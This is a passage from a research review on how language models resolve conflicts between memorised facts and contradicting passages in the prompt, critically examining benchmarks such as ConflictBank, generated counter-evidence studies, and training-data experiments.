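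The model also relied on only a few of the passages. On Natural Questions, about 17 of the 100 passages mentioned the answer on average. Chen and colleagues kept the original answer in the three passages the model weighted most and replaced it in the rest. The model still gave the original answer 69% of the time and the substitute 12%. If it had chosen the answer that more passages supported, it would have given the substitute more often.

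They also tried edits that make the original answer wrong without offering another. One question was when the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, last won their division, and the passage said that the 1995 Bills won it. The researchers changed "won" to "did not win" or "will win". When they gave the model 100 passages and changed every sentence containing the answer, it still gave the original answer 71% of the time after a negation and 87% after a change to the future tense. The original answer was still in the text, so the model may not have been answering from memory. A model that copies whichever date in the passage looks like an answer would do the same. It would also have a memorisation ratio near zero in a substitution test, despite hardly understanding the passage.

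### Generated counter-evidence

Xie and colleagues suspected that models were rejecting swapped passages because the passages made little sense. They therefore had ChatGPT write new ones. After establishing the model's original answer, they proceeded as follows:

1. They chose a substitute answer. If the model had answered a PopQA question correctly, they took an entity that has the same relation to something else in the database. For example, Néma, a town in Mauritania, replaced Paris as the capital of the Kingdom of France. If the model had been wrong, the correct answer became the substitute. For StrategyQA, they reversed the true-or-false answer.
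2. They turned the substitute into a claim, such as "Néma is the capital of Kingdom of France".
3. They asked ChatGPT for a short piece of evidence for the claim. The prompt allowed it to invent facts but required the result to be as realistic as possible.
4. An NLI model checked that the passage entailed the claim, and the researchers dropped the item if it did not.
5. The tested model received the passage and answered the question again, this time as multiple choice.

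The generated passages state the false claim and also argue for it, with details that a name swap would not add. The one about Néma cites the official website of the French government and places the royal palace in the town. Another attributes Vivaldi's opera *Orlando finto pazzo* to Yasunori Mitsuda, a composer of video game music, and supports this with an invented interview and an invented premiere in Milan.

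Models readily accepted the contradicting passages. When given two of them and none supporting the original answer, ChatGPT had a memorisation ratio of 3.7% on PopQA and GPT-4 had 8.9%. PaLM 2 had the highest ratio of the eight models, at 15.8%. The ratios varied more on StrategyQA, from 2.6% for ChatGPT to 44.9% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model.

The researchers also read 50 cases in which a model had kept its original answer, and in 34 of them they found a reason in the item itself. One passage claimed that snow is black. One question, about which sport "EuroBasket 1953" plays, revealed the answer. Another passage called *The Fly* a romance, but a film can be both a romance and science fiction horror. The ratios therefore probably overstate how strongly these models tend to keep their original answers. Still, the items would have been hard to write any other way, since a passage that contradicts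 the fact that snow is white has to claim something absurd.

### When another passage supports the model

A search engine often returns passages that contradict each other. Xie and colleagues therefore mixed passages that supported the original answer with passages that contradicted it. The table gives some of the memorisation ratios on PopQA, in percent, by how many of the passages supported the original answer.

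| Model | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 63.3 | 86.2 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.0 | 99.8 |
| Llama2-7B | 2.6 | 34.6 | 58.4 | 65.1 | 83.7 | 91.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7 | 29.5 | 45.9 | 56.2 | 74.6 | 98.6 |

Models mostly sided with the majority. Xie and colleagues also report a strong "confirmation bias", a preference for evidence that agrees with the model's existing answer. A model that picked one passage at random and answered from it would have a ratio of 33% with one supporting passage out of three and 50% with equal numbers on each side. GPT-4 is well above both figures. ChatGPT is slightly below them when there is only one supporting passage, and above 50% only when there are two on each side.

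That last increase is hard to interpret because the researchers used Wikipedia as well as generated text to get more passages, and a Wikipedia passage supports the correct answer. When the model's original answer was correct, the increase may simply have come from a better passage supporting that answer.

Authorship may also affect which passage a model prefers. Each tested model wrote the passages supporting its own memory, while ChatGPT wrote the contradicting ones. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), which compares passages written by language models with passages retrieved from Wikipedia, finds that the preference for generated text is usually strongest when the model wrote the text itself. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, only ChatGPT had written both sides, and it showed no preference for its memory when given one passage from each side. This fits the authorship explanation,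 but Vicuna-7B showed no preference for its memory either, and it had written only one side. In a pilot with 1,000 items, models were also equally receptive to contradicting passages from ChatGPT and from GPT-4.

The order of the passages had a large effect on some models. With one passage on each side, Llama2-7B had a memorisation ratio of 33.3% on PopQA when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last. For PaLM 2, the figures were 38.6% and 72.2%. Both models more often gave the answer from the last passage. The table's figure of 58.4% for Llama2-7B comes from passages in random order, so it is largely an average of two opposite results. Order made little difference for GPT-4, whose ratios were 60.9% and 62.7%, so its preference for the original answer is much better established.

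The models also relied more on memory for well-known subjects. On the most popular PopQA questions, measured by Wikipedia page views, GPT-4's ratio reached 80%. Xie and colleagues suggest that these facts appeared more often in its training data.

The most telling result may be in their appendix. They gave ChatGPT one passage supporting its original answer and one contradicting it, then cut one of them down to a bare statement of its answer. Shortening the contradicting passage reduced the share of substitute answers from 56.7% to 18.8%. Shortening the supporting passage barely changed the share of original answers, which went from 42.7% to 43.9%. Arguments for a claim apparently affected ChatGPT's answers only when the claim contradicted its memory.

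### Does incoherence explain the difference?

Xie and colleagues also tested their models with entity substitution, and the models often kept the original answer, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. This rules out the simple explanation that models had just become more receptive since 2021. The researchers attribute the models' resistance to the incoherent text that substitution produces. In their example, replacing "Washington D.C." with "London" produces the passage "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". ChatGPT still answers "Washington D.C." when asked for the capital of the USA.

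The sentence states that London is the capital, so a model working only from the text should answer "London". But the word "Washington" is still there, and a model could pick it up from the text rather than from memory. Anyone who knows the monument will also notice that the sentence puts it in the wrong city. A reader who knew nothing about the United States would find the sentence coherent, so part of what Xie and colleagues call incoherence is a further conflict between the text and memory, this time about where the monument stands.

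Leftover clues like "Washington" are common. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) reports that replacing only the exact answer left other forms of it in the passages for about a third of items. For example, "Catholic" remained after "Catholicism" was removed, and "British Broadcasting Corporation" remained after "BBC" was removed. *Faithfulness-QA* acknowledges that its software leaves pronouns and abbreviations unchanged, and that no NLI model checks the result. If a model gives the original answer after reading such a passage, it may have taken that answer from the passage.

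Graders for Longpre and colleagues rated 84% of same-type swaps fluent, but they were judging grammar, and the London sentence is grammatical. More relevant evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained a separate program to detect conflicting answers in a set of passages so that the system could decline to answer. After training on swapped passages, the program scored 98.6% on new sets of the same kind but only 13.6% on sets where the second answer came from a real ambiguity in the question. It had probably learned to recognise something specific to swapped passages.

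Incoherence therefore probably contributed, but there is good evidence that it was not the whole cause. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took Natural Questions passages with swapped names and changed only the prompt. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 had a memorisation ratio of 35.2%. The ratio fell to 16.6% when they added "based on the given text" to the question, and to 11.0% when they presented the passage as a statement by someone called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". It fell to 3.0% when they combined the Bob prompt with an explicit instruction and worked examples in which the right answer followed a false passage.

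That is about as low as ChatGPT's ratio with two generated passages, although the swapped passages were no more coherent than before. Much of the model's earlier reliance on memory seems to have come from an unclear task, since a plain prompt does not say whether the question is about the passage or about the world. The worked examples support this explanation, because the ratio with the plain prompt rose to 53.3% when they used true passages instead of false ones. A true passage usually agrees with the model's memory, so such examples do not show which to follow.

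Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran the opposite test, of whether coherent text is enough, in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*. They gave models a single generated sentence supporting the substitute answer, such as one stating that season 4 of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 15 episodes when the model's answer was 23. They used an NLI model to confirm that the sentence and the substitute answer had the same meaning, then lengthened the evidence in different ways. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose its original answer, as a percentage of all its answers.

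| Evidence | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 50.0 | 13.3 |
| The same sentence three times | 17.3 | 2.6 |
| The sentence and two paraphrases of the claim | 11.3 | 1.3 |

On Natural Questions, GPT-4 kept its original answer half the time when a short, clear, coherent sentence contradicted it. Repeating the sentence in paraphrase cut that rate by about two thirds, although repetition cannot have made the sentence more coherent. Adding new details reduced the rate much less. On a slightly smaller set of questions, GPT-4 kept its original answer 48.8% of the time after one sentence and 39.9% of the time after three sentences with supporting details.

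Other models reacted differently. On Natural Questions, Llama2-7B chose its original answer only 7.2% of the time after reading one contradicting sentence. Claude 3.5 did so only 2.0% of the time, but it chose "uncertain" 41.6% of the time, so its low rate of original answers does not show that it deferred to the text.

Generated passages may also have advantages besides avoiding a botched edit. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* compares them with intact Wikipedia passages of nearly the same length. Each model received one passage of each kind, and only one of them led to the correct answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 was right 91.3% of the time when the generated passage led to the correct answer and 17.7% of the time when the Wikipedia passage did. Models rarely answered from memory. In a subset where GPT-3.5's closed-book answer differed from both passages, it gave that answer less than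 1% of the time.

The paper identifies two reasons for the preference. Generated passages shared more words with the question, and the preference was stronger where this gap was wider. They were also complete, whereas the retrieval system had cut Wikipedia articles into blocks of about 100 words. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 write longer passages and cut those to the same length, its preference for them weakened. Among the cases where its answer matched one of the two passages, it matched the generated one about 88% of the time when that passage was complete and about 74% when it was truncated. Both reasons would also favour the passages of Xie and colleagues, which ChatGPT wrote to support one specific claim, over an ordinary passage with a swapped name.

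### Other differences between the experiments

Comparing the headline figures of 2021 and 2023 involves many changes besides the way of writing the contradiction.

| | Longpre and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | T5, up to 11 billion parameters | Eight chat models, including GPT-4 |
| Training for the test | On thousands of similar questions, with passages that often lacked the answer | None |
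| Questions | Natural Questions and NewsQA | PopQA and StrategyQA |
| Instruction | None beyond the question and passage | Answer according to the given information |
| Check on the edited text | None for each item | NLI model must confirm that it supports the substitute answer |

Training is probably the most important of these for the 2021 results. Chen and colleagues found that most of the memory their model drew on came from its final round of training, on questions and answers, rather than from the general text it had learned from earlier. "Memory" in these experiments therefore often meant the answer to a training question, while for ChatGPT and GPT-4 it meant whatever they had absorbed from a large body of text.

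The results also depend on the choice of questions, as the previous table shows for GPT-4. PopQA contains many obscure subjects, while Natural Questions tends to cover better-known ones. Li and colleagues asked each model the same question in seven wordings and used the agreement among its answers to measure how firm they were. Every model changed its firmer answers less often. Li and colleagues dispute Xie and colleagues' conclusion that models are highly receptive to coherent evidence, and their results suggest that this conclusion depended partly on the use of PopQA.

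The NLI check could also have made models look more receptive. Li and colleagues warn that such a checker is itself a language model whose memory may bias it. If it tended to reject passages that contradicted famous facts, the test would have excluded the facts on which models were least likely to change their answers. Their data may show a small effect of this kind, since GPT-4's 50.0% in the table became 48.8% once they removed questions for which ChatGPT could not produce acceptable longer evidence.

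Xie and colleagues avoided most of these problems by running both methods on the same models, but the two methods appear to have covered different sets of questions. According to their description, the substitution replaced mentions of the correct answer in a passage that the model had written from memory, so it applied where the model had been right. The generated passages also covered the many questions that the model had got wrong, and in those cases the passage supported the correct answer. A model may well accept a correct name for a film's producer more easily than the claim that London is the capital of the United States, however well either passage is written.

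The effect of model size also remained unclear. Longpre and colleagues found that larger models relied more on memory. Xie and colleagues found the same with swapped names when they compared small and large versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and they suggest that larger models are more sensitive to incoherent sentences. But Zhou and colleagues also used swapped names and found that larger models were more likely to give up a memorised answer, with both the plain and the improved prompts. If sensitivity to incoherence were the main effect of size, the larger models should have been less likely to do so.

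## ConflictBank: false, dated and ambiguous claims, in prompts and in training data

A text can contradict a model's memory without being false if the fact has changed since training or the text is about another person with the same name. Su and colleagues built ConflictBank to compare these two cases with plain misinformation. They also added contradictions to training data to test how a model behaves when its memory is inconsistent.

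### From one fact to four passages

ConflictBank starts from a copy of Wikidata dated 2 April 2024. Each fact becomes a group of five items:

(s, r, o, s_d, o_d)

Here *s* is the subject, *r* the relation and *o* the object, and s_d and o_d are short descriptions of the subject and object. In the running example, the subject is Anne Hathaway ("American actress"), the relation is receiving an award, and the object is the Primetime Emmy Award. The researchers kept the 100 most frequent relations, with one object for each pair of subject and relation, which left 2,863,205 facts. A template turns each fact into a claim, such as "Anne Hathaway received Primetime Emmy Award".

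Next, the software picks a substitute that occurs with the same relation elsewhere in the data. In the example, it picks the Hugo Award, a prize for science fiction. It then puts the substitute into three claims.

| Cause of conflict | What changes | Resulting claim |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | The object | Anne Hathaway received the Hugo Award |
| Temporal | The object, plus a future date | Anne Hathaway received the Hugo Award on 20 April 2033 |
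| Semantic | The object and the description of the subject | Anne Hathaway, an American writer, received the Hugo Award |

For the semantic claim, Meta's open model Llama 3 70B writes a new description of the subject to fit the new object, so that the name seems to refer to a different entity with the same name. The example in the prompt for this step changes Franck Dupont from a French local councillor to a Nigerian politician, to fit the claim that he is governor of Taraba State.

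The same model then writes a passage supporting each claim, including the original, in the style of Wikipedia, a book or a news report. In the sample news report, the actress wins the Hugo for her first novel, *Stellar Echoes*. The dated passage tells much the same story in the form of a biography chapter, and the passage about the namesake describes a writer in a small New York apartment. Xie and colleagues generated counter-evidence in the same way, but on a far smaller scale. Writing the ConflictBank passages took 120 hours on 16 graphics processors.

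Three filters follow:

1. A search for phrases such as "I apologize" removes passages in which the model refused to invent the facts.
2. An NLI model checks that each passage entails its claim.
3. A classifier, trained on the data of Xie and colleagues, checks that each contradicting passage conflicts with the passage for the original claim. The researchers judged 200 of its decisions themselves and found over 95% of them correct.

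| Passages left | Original | Misinformation | Dated | Namesake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 2,863,205 | 2,863,205 | 2,863,205 | 2,863,205 |
| After the search for refusals | 2,687,972 | 2,601,469 | 2,535,547 | 2,657,879 |
| After the NLI check | 1,991,218 | 1,878,340 | 1,650,026 | 1,934,269 |
| After the conflict check | 553,117 | 553,117 | 553,117 | 553,117 |

ConflictBank's headline size of 7,453,853 claim-evidence pairs counts everything left after the NLI check. It includes almost two million passages that support the original fact, and many others that never passed the conflict check. The 553,117 questions come from the facts for which all four passages survived every filter, about 19% of the total. The NLI check removed 35% of the remaining dated passages and between 26% and 28% of each other kind. Since it also rejected about a quarter of the passages for true claims,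 many of these rejections probably had little to do with whether the claim was false.

### Whether the claims contradict anything

Among the examples in the ConflictBank paper, only a false birthplace strictly rules out the original fact. The claim that Anne Hathaway won a Hugo is false, as far as Wikidata records, but it is compatible with the original claim that she won an Emmy. The passage for the original claim also mentions an Academy Award and a Golden Globe, so "Which award did Anne Hathaway receive?" has several true answers. Similarly, a person can have worked for more than one employer or attended more than one university.

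Five volunteers checked 200 examples and found one ambiguous conflict. The passage placed Daniel Rousse at the Technical University of Liberec but also mentioned his work at the École de technologie supérieure, his actual employer. Su and colleagues kept the item because they thought the mention didn't affect the conflict. But people can change jobs or hold two at once, so two passages that name different employers can both be true. The volunteers and the classifier probably counted passages as contradictory whenever they supported different answers to the same question, which is a looser standard than logical contradiction.

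Another problem is that a dated claim can be compatible with the fact it is supposed to contradict. In one of the researchers' examples, the original fact is that Elon Musk is the CEO of Tesla, and the conflicting claim is that he is the CEO of Google in 2035. Both can be true because they concern different times. The researchers chose future dates so that the claims would not collide with updates a model had already learned. This is a reasonable way to simulate news, but it also means that the model has learned nothing about that period. The software made a dated claim for all 2,863,205 facts, presumably including birthplaces, which no later event can change.

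Namesake claims raise the same difficulty as the two sinking boats that Bowman and colleagues discuss. If the writer and the actress are two people, the claims about the Emmy and the Hugo don't conflict. The sample passages introduce an American writer without mentioning that she is not the actress, so a reader could take them to be about the same person or about someone else. The question gives only the name, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

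### One contradicting passage, or one on each side

Su and colleagues tested twelve models from four families: Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Alibaba's Qwen1.5. The smallest had 0.5 billion parameters and the largest 72 billion.

When the prompt contained a single contradicting passage, every model had a memorisation ratio below 50%, and most were far below. The scale of the paper's chart ends at 10% for the Llama and Qwen models and at 40% for Gemma. Llama 2 70B had a ratio of 9.45% for misinformation, 7.77% for dated claims and 3.73% for namesakes. The paper attributes these three figures to the test with two opposed passages, but they must belong to the single-passage test, since the ratios in the two-passage test were all above 50%.

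The ratio was lower for dated and namesake claims in every model. The researchers infer that such claims confuse models more than outright errors because they seem reasonable. A simpler explanation is that a model can accept them without contradicting anything it learned. If the prompt's only passage is about a writer who won a Hugo, "Hugo Award" is a sensible answer to a question about the person in that passage. A model that was slightly less likely to accept false claims than new information would produce the same ordering.

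In the second test, the prompt contained both the original passage and a contradicting one, in random order. The table gives the average memorisation ratio over the three causes, in percent, with parameter counts in brackets.

| Family | Memorisation ratio, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Gemma | 76.46 (2B), 70.14 (7B) |
| Llama 2 | 76.97 (7B), 71.85 (13B), 65.48 (70B) |
| Llama 3 | 75.00 (8B), 68.33 (70B) |
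| Qwen1.5 | 77.27 (0.5B), 69.71 (4B), 69.53 (7B), 64.51 (14B), 60.21 (72B) |

All twelve models scored above 50%, which the researchers, like Xie and colleagues, call confirmation bias. The vagueness of the questions could also explain these scores. Someone who asks about Anne Hathaway without further detail most likely means the actress and an award she has already won, so for the dated and namesake items the original answer fits the question better. The later version of the paper adds OpenAI's GPT-4o and reports results similar to those for the open models.

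In every family, the larger models had lower ratios, and Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible to conflicting information. Longpre and colleagues found the opposite with swapped names. However, each model faced only questions it had already answered correctly, and the differences between these sets may account for part of the trend. A large model answers more questions correctly without a passage, so its set probably includes more obscure facts, and contradicting passages tend to change models' answers about such facts more easily. A small model's set includes more questions that it answered correctly by guessing. If it tends to guess option B, those will mostly be questions where B is the original answer, and it may pick B again when two passages disagree. Comparing the models on questions that all of them had answered correctly would help to separate these effects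 from the effect of size.

The order of the passages mattered more than size did.

| Model | Contradicting passage last | Original passage last | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 59.70 | 80.93 | 69.97 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.97 | 92.81 | 65.48 |
| Llama 3 70B | 53.11 | 84.35 | 68.33 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 40.91 | 78.20 | 59.71 |

Each figure for random order is about halfway between two quite different results, as it was for Llama2-7B in Xie and colleagues' tests.

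With the contradicting passage last, the ratio was 56.44% for Llama 2 7B and 38.97% for the 70B model. The researchers take this as a sign that larger models favour later passages, but the results with the original passage last do not support that. If random order again gives the midpoint, the 7B model must have scored about 97% or 98% in that order, compared with 92.81% for the 70B model. A stronger preference for the last passage should have raised the larger model's ratio there, but the larger model chose the substitute more often in both orders.

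### Naming the year or the person

In another test, the researchers added the missing detail to the question, the year or a description of the person, and again supplied both passages. The memorisation ratio fell from 67.52% (67.62% in the chart) to 8.31% for Llama 3 70B, from 64.51% to 9.10% for Llama 2 70B, from 59.08% to 11.00% for Qwen1.5 72B, and from 70.27% to 30.94% for Gemma 7B.

Su and colleagues conclude that models trust external text more when it is specific and detailed. But the detail also changed the correct answer. Suppose the question is which award Anne Hathaway received in 2033, and the prompt contains one passage about an Emmy in 2010 and another about a Hugo in 2033. Only the Hugo is supported. A model could give that answer by matching the question to the right passage, while still storing the claim that she has an Emmy. Answering "Emmy" would be a reading mistake, whatever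 the model had learned in training.

On this interpretation, the 8.31% is close to an error rate, and the 67.52% mostly reflects how Llama 3 resolved an ambiguous question. Gemma's 30.94% then looks like a sign of weak reading comprehension rather than firm memory. Smaller models may be worse at using the added detail. After further training on correct passages, Qwen1.5-4B fell only from 57.33% to 43.87%.

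These figures probably cover only the dated and namesake questions, although the chart's caption describes them as averages over all three causes. The caption cannot be right if the misinformation questions stayed as they were, because their ratio with two passages was above 50%, and including them would have kept the average above about 17%.

### Contradictions in the training data

For the training experiment, Su and colleagues continued training three open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-4B, on ConflictBank passages. They made four versions of each model, with original and contradicting passages in ratios of 1:0, 2:1, 1:1 and 2:3. Each version trained for 4,500 steps on 1.06 billion tokens. The table shows how often, in percent, each version chose the original answer, first without a passage in the prompt and then with the original passage.

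| Mix | Llama 3 8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen1.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 54.43 / 99.67 | 58.29 / 99.52 | 70.83 / 99.82 |
| 2:1 | 36.53 / 99.33 | 36.38 / 99.15 | 66.65 / 99.82 |
| 1:1 | 34.23 / 99.47 | 31.66 / 93.77 | 65.39 / 99.82 |
| 2:3 | 32.70 / 99.73 | 29.84 / 94.98 | 61.03 / 99.88 |

The paper reports drops of 41.5% for "LLaMA2-7B" and 37.6% for Mistral-7B at the 2:1 mix. The Mistral figure matches the relative drop from 58.29 to 36.38. The 41.5% figure does not match the chart, because Llama 2 7B was not in this experiment and the values for Llama 3 8B give a relative drop of 32.9%. Qwen's relative drop at 2:1 was only 5.9%, far smaller than any of these figures.

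For Llama and Mistral, most of the drop in accuracy came with the first addition of contradicting text. Mistral's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when the share of contradicting text rose from zero to a third, and by another 6.5 when the share rose to three fifths. Its accuracy was then not far above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

It is harder to tell how much of the drop the contradictions themselves caused. The total amount of text was fixed, so a version trained on more contradicting passages was also trained on fewer correct ones. If the proportions refer to tokens, correct text fell from 1.06 billion tokens to about 0.7 billion at 2:1 and 0.4 billion at 2:3. Some of the drop could come from this reduction in correct text. Training another version with unrelated text in place of the contradictions would have shown how much.

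The researchers also drew the contradicting passages at random from all three causes, so many of them concerned a future year or a namesake. A model might learn from such a passage that a writer called Anne Hathaway won a Hugo, which is compatible with the actress's Emmy. If it later answers "Hugo" to a question that doesn't specify which Anne Hathaway, it may still remember the Emmy.

When the original passage was in the prompt, nearly all the answers returned to the original. Su and colleagues conclude that planted conflicts do not affect a model's ability to follow external evidence, and recommend retrieval as a remedy for inconsistent memory. The Llama and Qwen results support this, but for Mistral the share of other answers rose from 0.5% to 6.2% at the 1:1 mix. The test was also easy, because the model only had to match a passage to one of four options, and nothing in the prompt contradicted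 the passage.

The researchers then gave the four versions of Qwen1.5-4B contradicting passages. The table shows the share of substitute answers, in percent.

| Mix in training | Contradicting passage only | Both passages, random order | Both passages, contradicting one last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 97.5 | 41.79 | 77.52 |
| 2:1 | 98.36 | 43.78 | 82.08 |
| 1:1 | 98.51 | 42.97 | 80.71 |
| 2:3 | 98.19 | 43.24 | 80.54 |

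ConflictBank interprets this as a growing reliance on external text once memory is inconsistent. All nine figures for the mixed versions are higher than those for the 1:0 version, which gives this interpretation some support. But the differences are small, they do not grow with the share of contradictions, and they come from a single training run per mix. Qwen's memory also suffered the least, so a test on Mistral or Llama might have shown a clearer effect.

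The paper's text calls these figures original answer ratios, but the chart correctly labels them "counter answer ratio", the share of substitute answers. If the text were right, Qwen would have kept its original answer 97.5% of the time when it saw only a contradicting passage, which is the reverse of the result.

The version in the NeurIPS 2024 proceedings still contains this slip and the 41.5% figure. Su and colleagues also changed the worked example, which was consistent in the first version, from August 2024, but no longer is. In the misinformation claim, Hathaway now wins a Nobel Prize, although the answer options still include the Hugo. The dated and namesake claims mention the Hugo, but their passages describe a Nobel Prize, a mismatch that the NLI filter is meant to remove.

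### How training data creates a preference for memory

ConflictBank shows that contradictory training text can weaken a model's memory of a fact, but it does not explain why models come to rely on memory over a passage in the prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* by training small models from scratch on invented biographies, so they controlled every fact in the training data.

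The researchers invented 50,000 people for training, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university and a field of study, and another 50,000 who did not appear in the training data. The training texts, test passages and questions all used different wordings, so a model could not succeed by repeating a memorised string. At regular intervals, the researchers measured how well the model recalled facts about people from training, how well it found facts about new people in a passage, and whether it followed the passage or its training data when a passage gave wrong values for people from training.

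The first experiments varied how often a fact appeared within a document. When each fact appeared only once per document, the models learned to recall facts but not to use a passage. In another set, each document described three people, with two differently worded paragraphs per person, in shuffled order. A model has to predict the first mention of a birth city from memory, but it can copy the second from the earlier paragraph. Models trained on these documents learned both skills, copying before recall. When a passage contradicted a fact they had learned, however, they consistently followed the passage, even for facts they recalled with high confidence.

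Next, the researchers made some of the documents inconsistent by altering 1%, 5% or 10% of the values in the leading paragraphs and leaving the later paragraphs correct. Even at 1%, the models moved from preferring the passage to preferring memory as training went on. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that with 1% of the values altered, copying from the passage is right at most 99% of the time, so once a model's recall is more accurate than that, it predicts the next word better by relying on memory.

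As the models used passages less, they also became worse at using them, even for people they knew nothing about. Making some people much more common than others in the training data prevented most of this decline, at least when few values were wrong. The researchers used a Zipf distribution, in which the person at rank *k* appears in proportion to 1/*k*. For 50,000 people, this gives the top 5% about 74% of all appearances and the bottom 5% less than 0.5%. The table shows how often the models, at the end of training, correctly answered questions about new people from a passage.

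| Altered values | All people equally common | Zipf distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

Rare people appear too seldom in the training data for a model to memorise them well, so it continues to benefit from reading the passage. When the passage conflicted with memory, these models came to follow memory for the most common people and the passage for the rarest, sometimes even when they could have recalled the right answer. When the training data had a skewed distribution but no altered values, the models followed the passage however confident their memory was.

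These results help to explain why they seem to disagree with ConflictBank, where contradictory training data pushed Qwen slightly towards the passage. Kim and colleagues put the contradictions inside a document, so the model learned that earlier text does not reliably predict what follows, which makes context less useful. Su and colleagues mostly put them in separate passages, so what the model learned about a person from one passage conflicted with what it learned from another, which makes memory less useful. The same explanation fits the T5 models of Longpre and colleagues, whose training passages often lacked the answer.

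The biography models had only eight layers, and real training data is much messier. Kim and colleagues therefore examined versions of Pythia, the open model family that Du and colleagues used, saved during training. These models also learned to use passages before they could recall facts well, and their preference shifted from the passage to memory as training continued. The final preference for memory was stronger in larger models, which fits Longpre and colleagues' size trend but not ConflictBank's. This evidence is correlational because nobody varied Pythia's training text.

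Further training on instructions reversed the preference. The share of original answers in a conflict fell from 86.8% to 18.3% in Pythia-6.9B and from 55.1% to 21.4% in Olmo-7B. The corresponding memorisation ratios fell from 94% to 19% and from 59% to 23%. This reversal may partly explain why the chat models that Xie and colleagues tested accepted contradicting passages so readily, and it makes comparisons between base and chat models risky.

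*Context-Parametric Inversion* reports that reliance on the context in conflicts rose early in instruction tuning, as expected, but then gradually declined as tuning continued. This is compatible with the finding of Kim and colleagues if reliance stayed above its starting level, since they compared models only before and after tuning. Still, knowing that a model is instruction-tuned is not enough to predict which source it will follow.

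Kim and colleagues could also adjust how much their biography models relied on memory after the initial training. A short second round of training, with 1,000 people and 500 steps, made a model rely less on memory if the documents were consistent and more if they contained altered values. They suggest using noisier documents to train systems that search the open web, and clean ones for systems that draw on curated legal or medical databases. They also warn that common ways of cleaning training data, such as removing duplicates and balancing topics, could impair a model's ability to combine memory with information in the prompt.

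If frequency in training matters this much, models should change their answers less often when the contradicted fact is well known. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested this on 450 PopQA questions with five recent models, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency. Each model first answered the question and then saw a sentence giving a different answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the new answer for 95.3% of the least-viewed third of subjects and 71.7% of the most-viewed third. The figures were 84.6% and 53.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, but nearly equal for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 96.0% and 94.5%. When the models had not stated an answer first, page views made almost no difference for four of the five, so frequency seems to matter mainly after a model has given its own answer.

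The number of appearances is also only a rough measure of how well a model has learned a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares two ways of teaching new facts to Qwen3 models. After training on the same sentence repeatedly, the models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than strict. After training on restatements, questions with answers, and implications of the fact, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. These results concern how flexibly a model can use a fact, not whether it keeps to the fact when a passage contradicts it. But they suggest that a model stores a fact differently when it has seen it in many forms than when it has seen it many times in the same words.

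It is less clear what happens to facts that appear in several versions. Augenstein reports that models resisted the context more when a fact was of a changeable kind, and that this was the strongest and most consistent sign of resistance, ahead of popularity. This is surprising because contradictory versions might be expected to leave a weak memory that gives way easily. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect by counting how often editors had revised each subject's Wikidata entry, and found none after accounting for page views. The two studies used different questions. PopQA mostly asks about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and revisions to those entries may reflect editors' habits more than changes in the world. The count also covered the whole entry rather than the fact in question.

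The biography experiments suggest one possible explanation for Augenstein's result. A document about a changeable fact often gives several values for it, as a list of past champions does, and a model trained on many such documents may learn that a single mention is weak evidence. This is a conjecture, because the altered values in those experiments were random errors rather than values that had once been correct.

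## Contradictions taken from real documents and changed facts

Most invented contradictions set a false passage against a model's correct memory, but retrieval systems exist largely for the opposite case, where a correct document should replace a wrong or outdated answer. Invented passages also differ from ordinary text. Random substitutions are often absurd, generated counter-evidence argues for its claim more directly than ordinary prose does, and ConflictBank's dated claims describe future events that nobody has reported on. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) adds that invented contradictions are mostly explicit, while those between real documents can take some reasoning to notice. Several groups have therefore looked for contradictions that already exist.

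### Disagreements on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors attach tags to text that contradicts itself or another article. In February 2024, Hou and colleagues collected about 1,200 articles with such tags. They checked 261 tags, judged 130 valid, and wrote 253 test items, which took about half an hour per tag. Each item has a question and two passages that lead to different answers. In one item, the passages disagree on whether two or three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse. The contradiction is implicit in 36% of the items. For example, one passage on the sinking of the *Lusitania* gives the number of survivors, and the reader has to get the other passage's figure by subtracting 1,195 from 1,959.

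Neither passage's answer is the correct one, so the researchers counted a reply as correct only if it gave both answers, presented them as contradictory and preferred neither. They graded five models from 2023 and 2024 on 48 items. When the prompt contained only one of the two passages, the models gave that passage's answer 83% to 98% of the time. When it contained both, few replies were correct unless the prompt also told the model to watch for contradictions.

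| Model | Both passages, correct (%) | With an instruction about contradictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.1 | 20.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.2 | 14.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.2 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.4 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4 | 6.3 | 10.4 |

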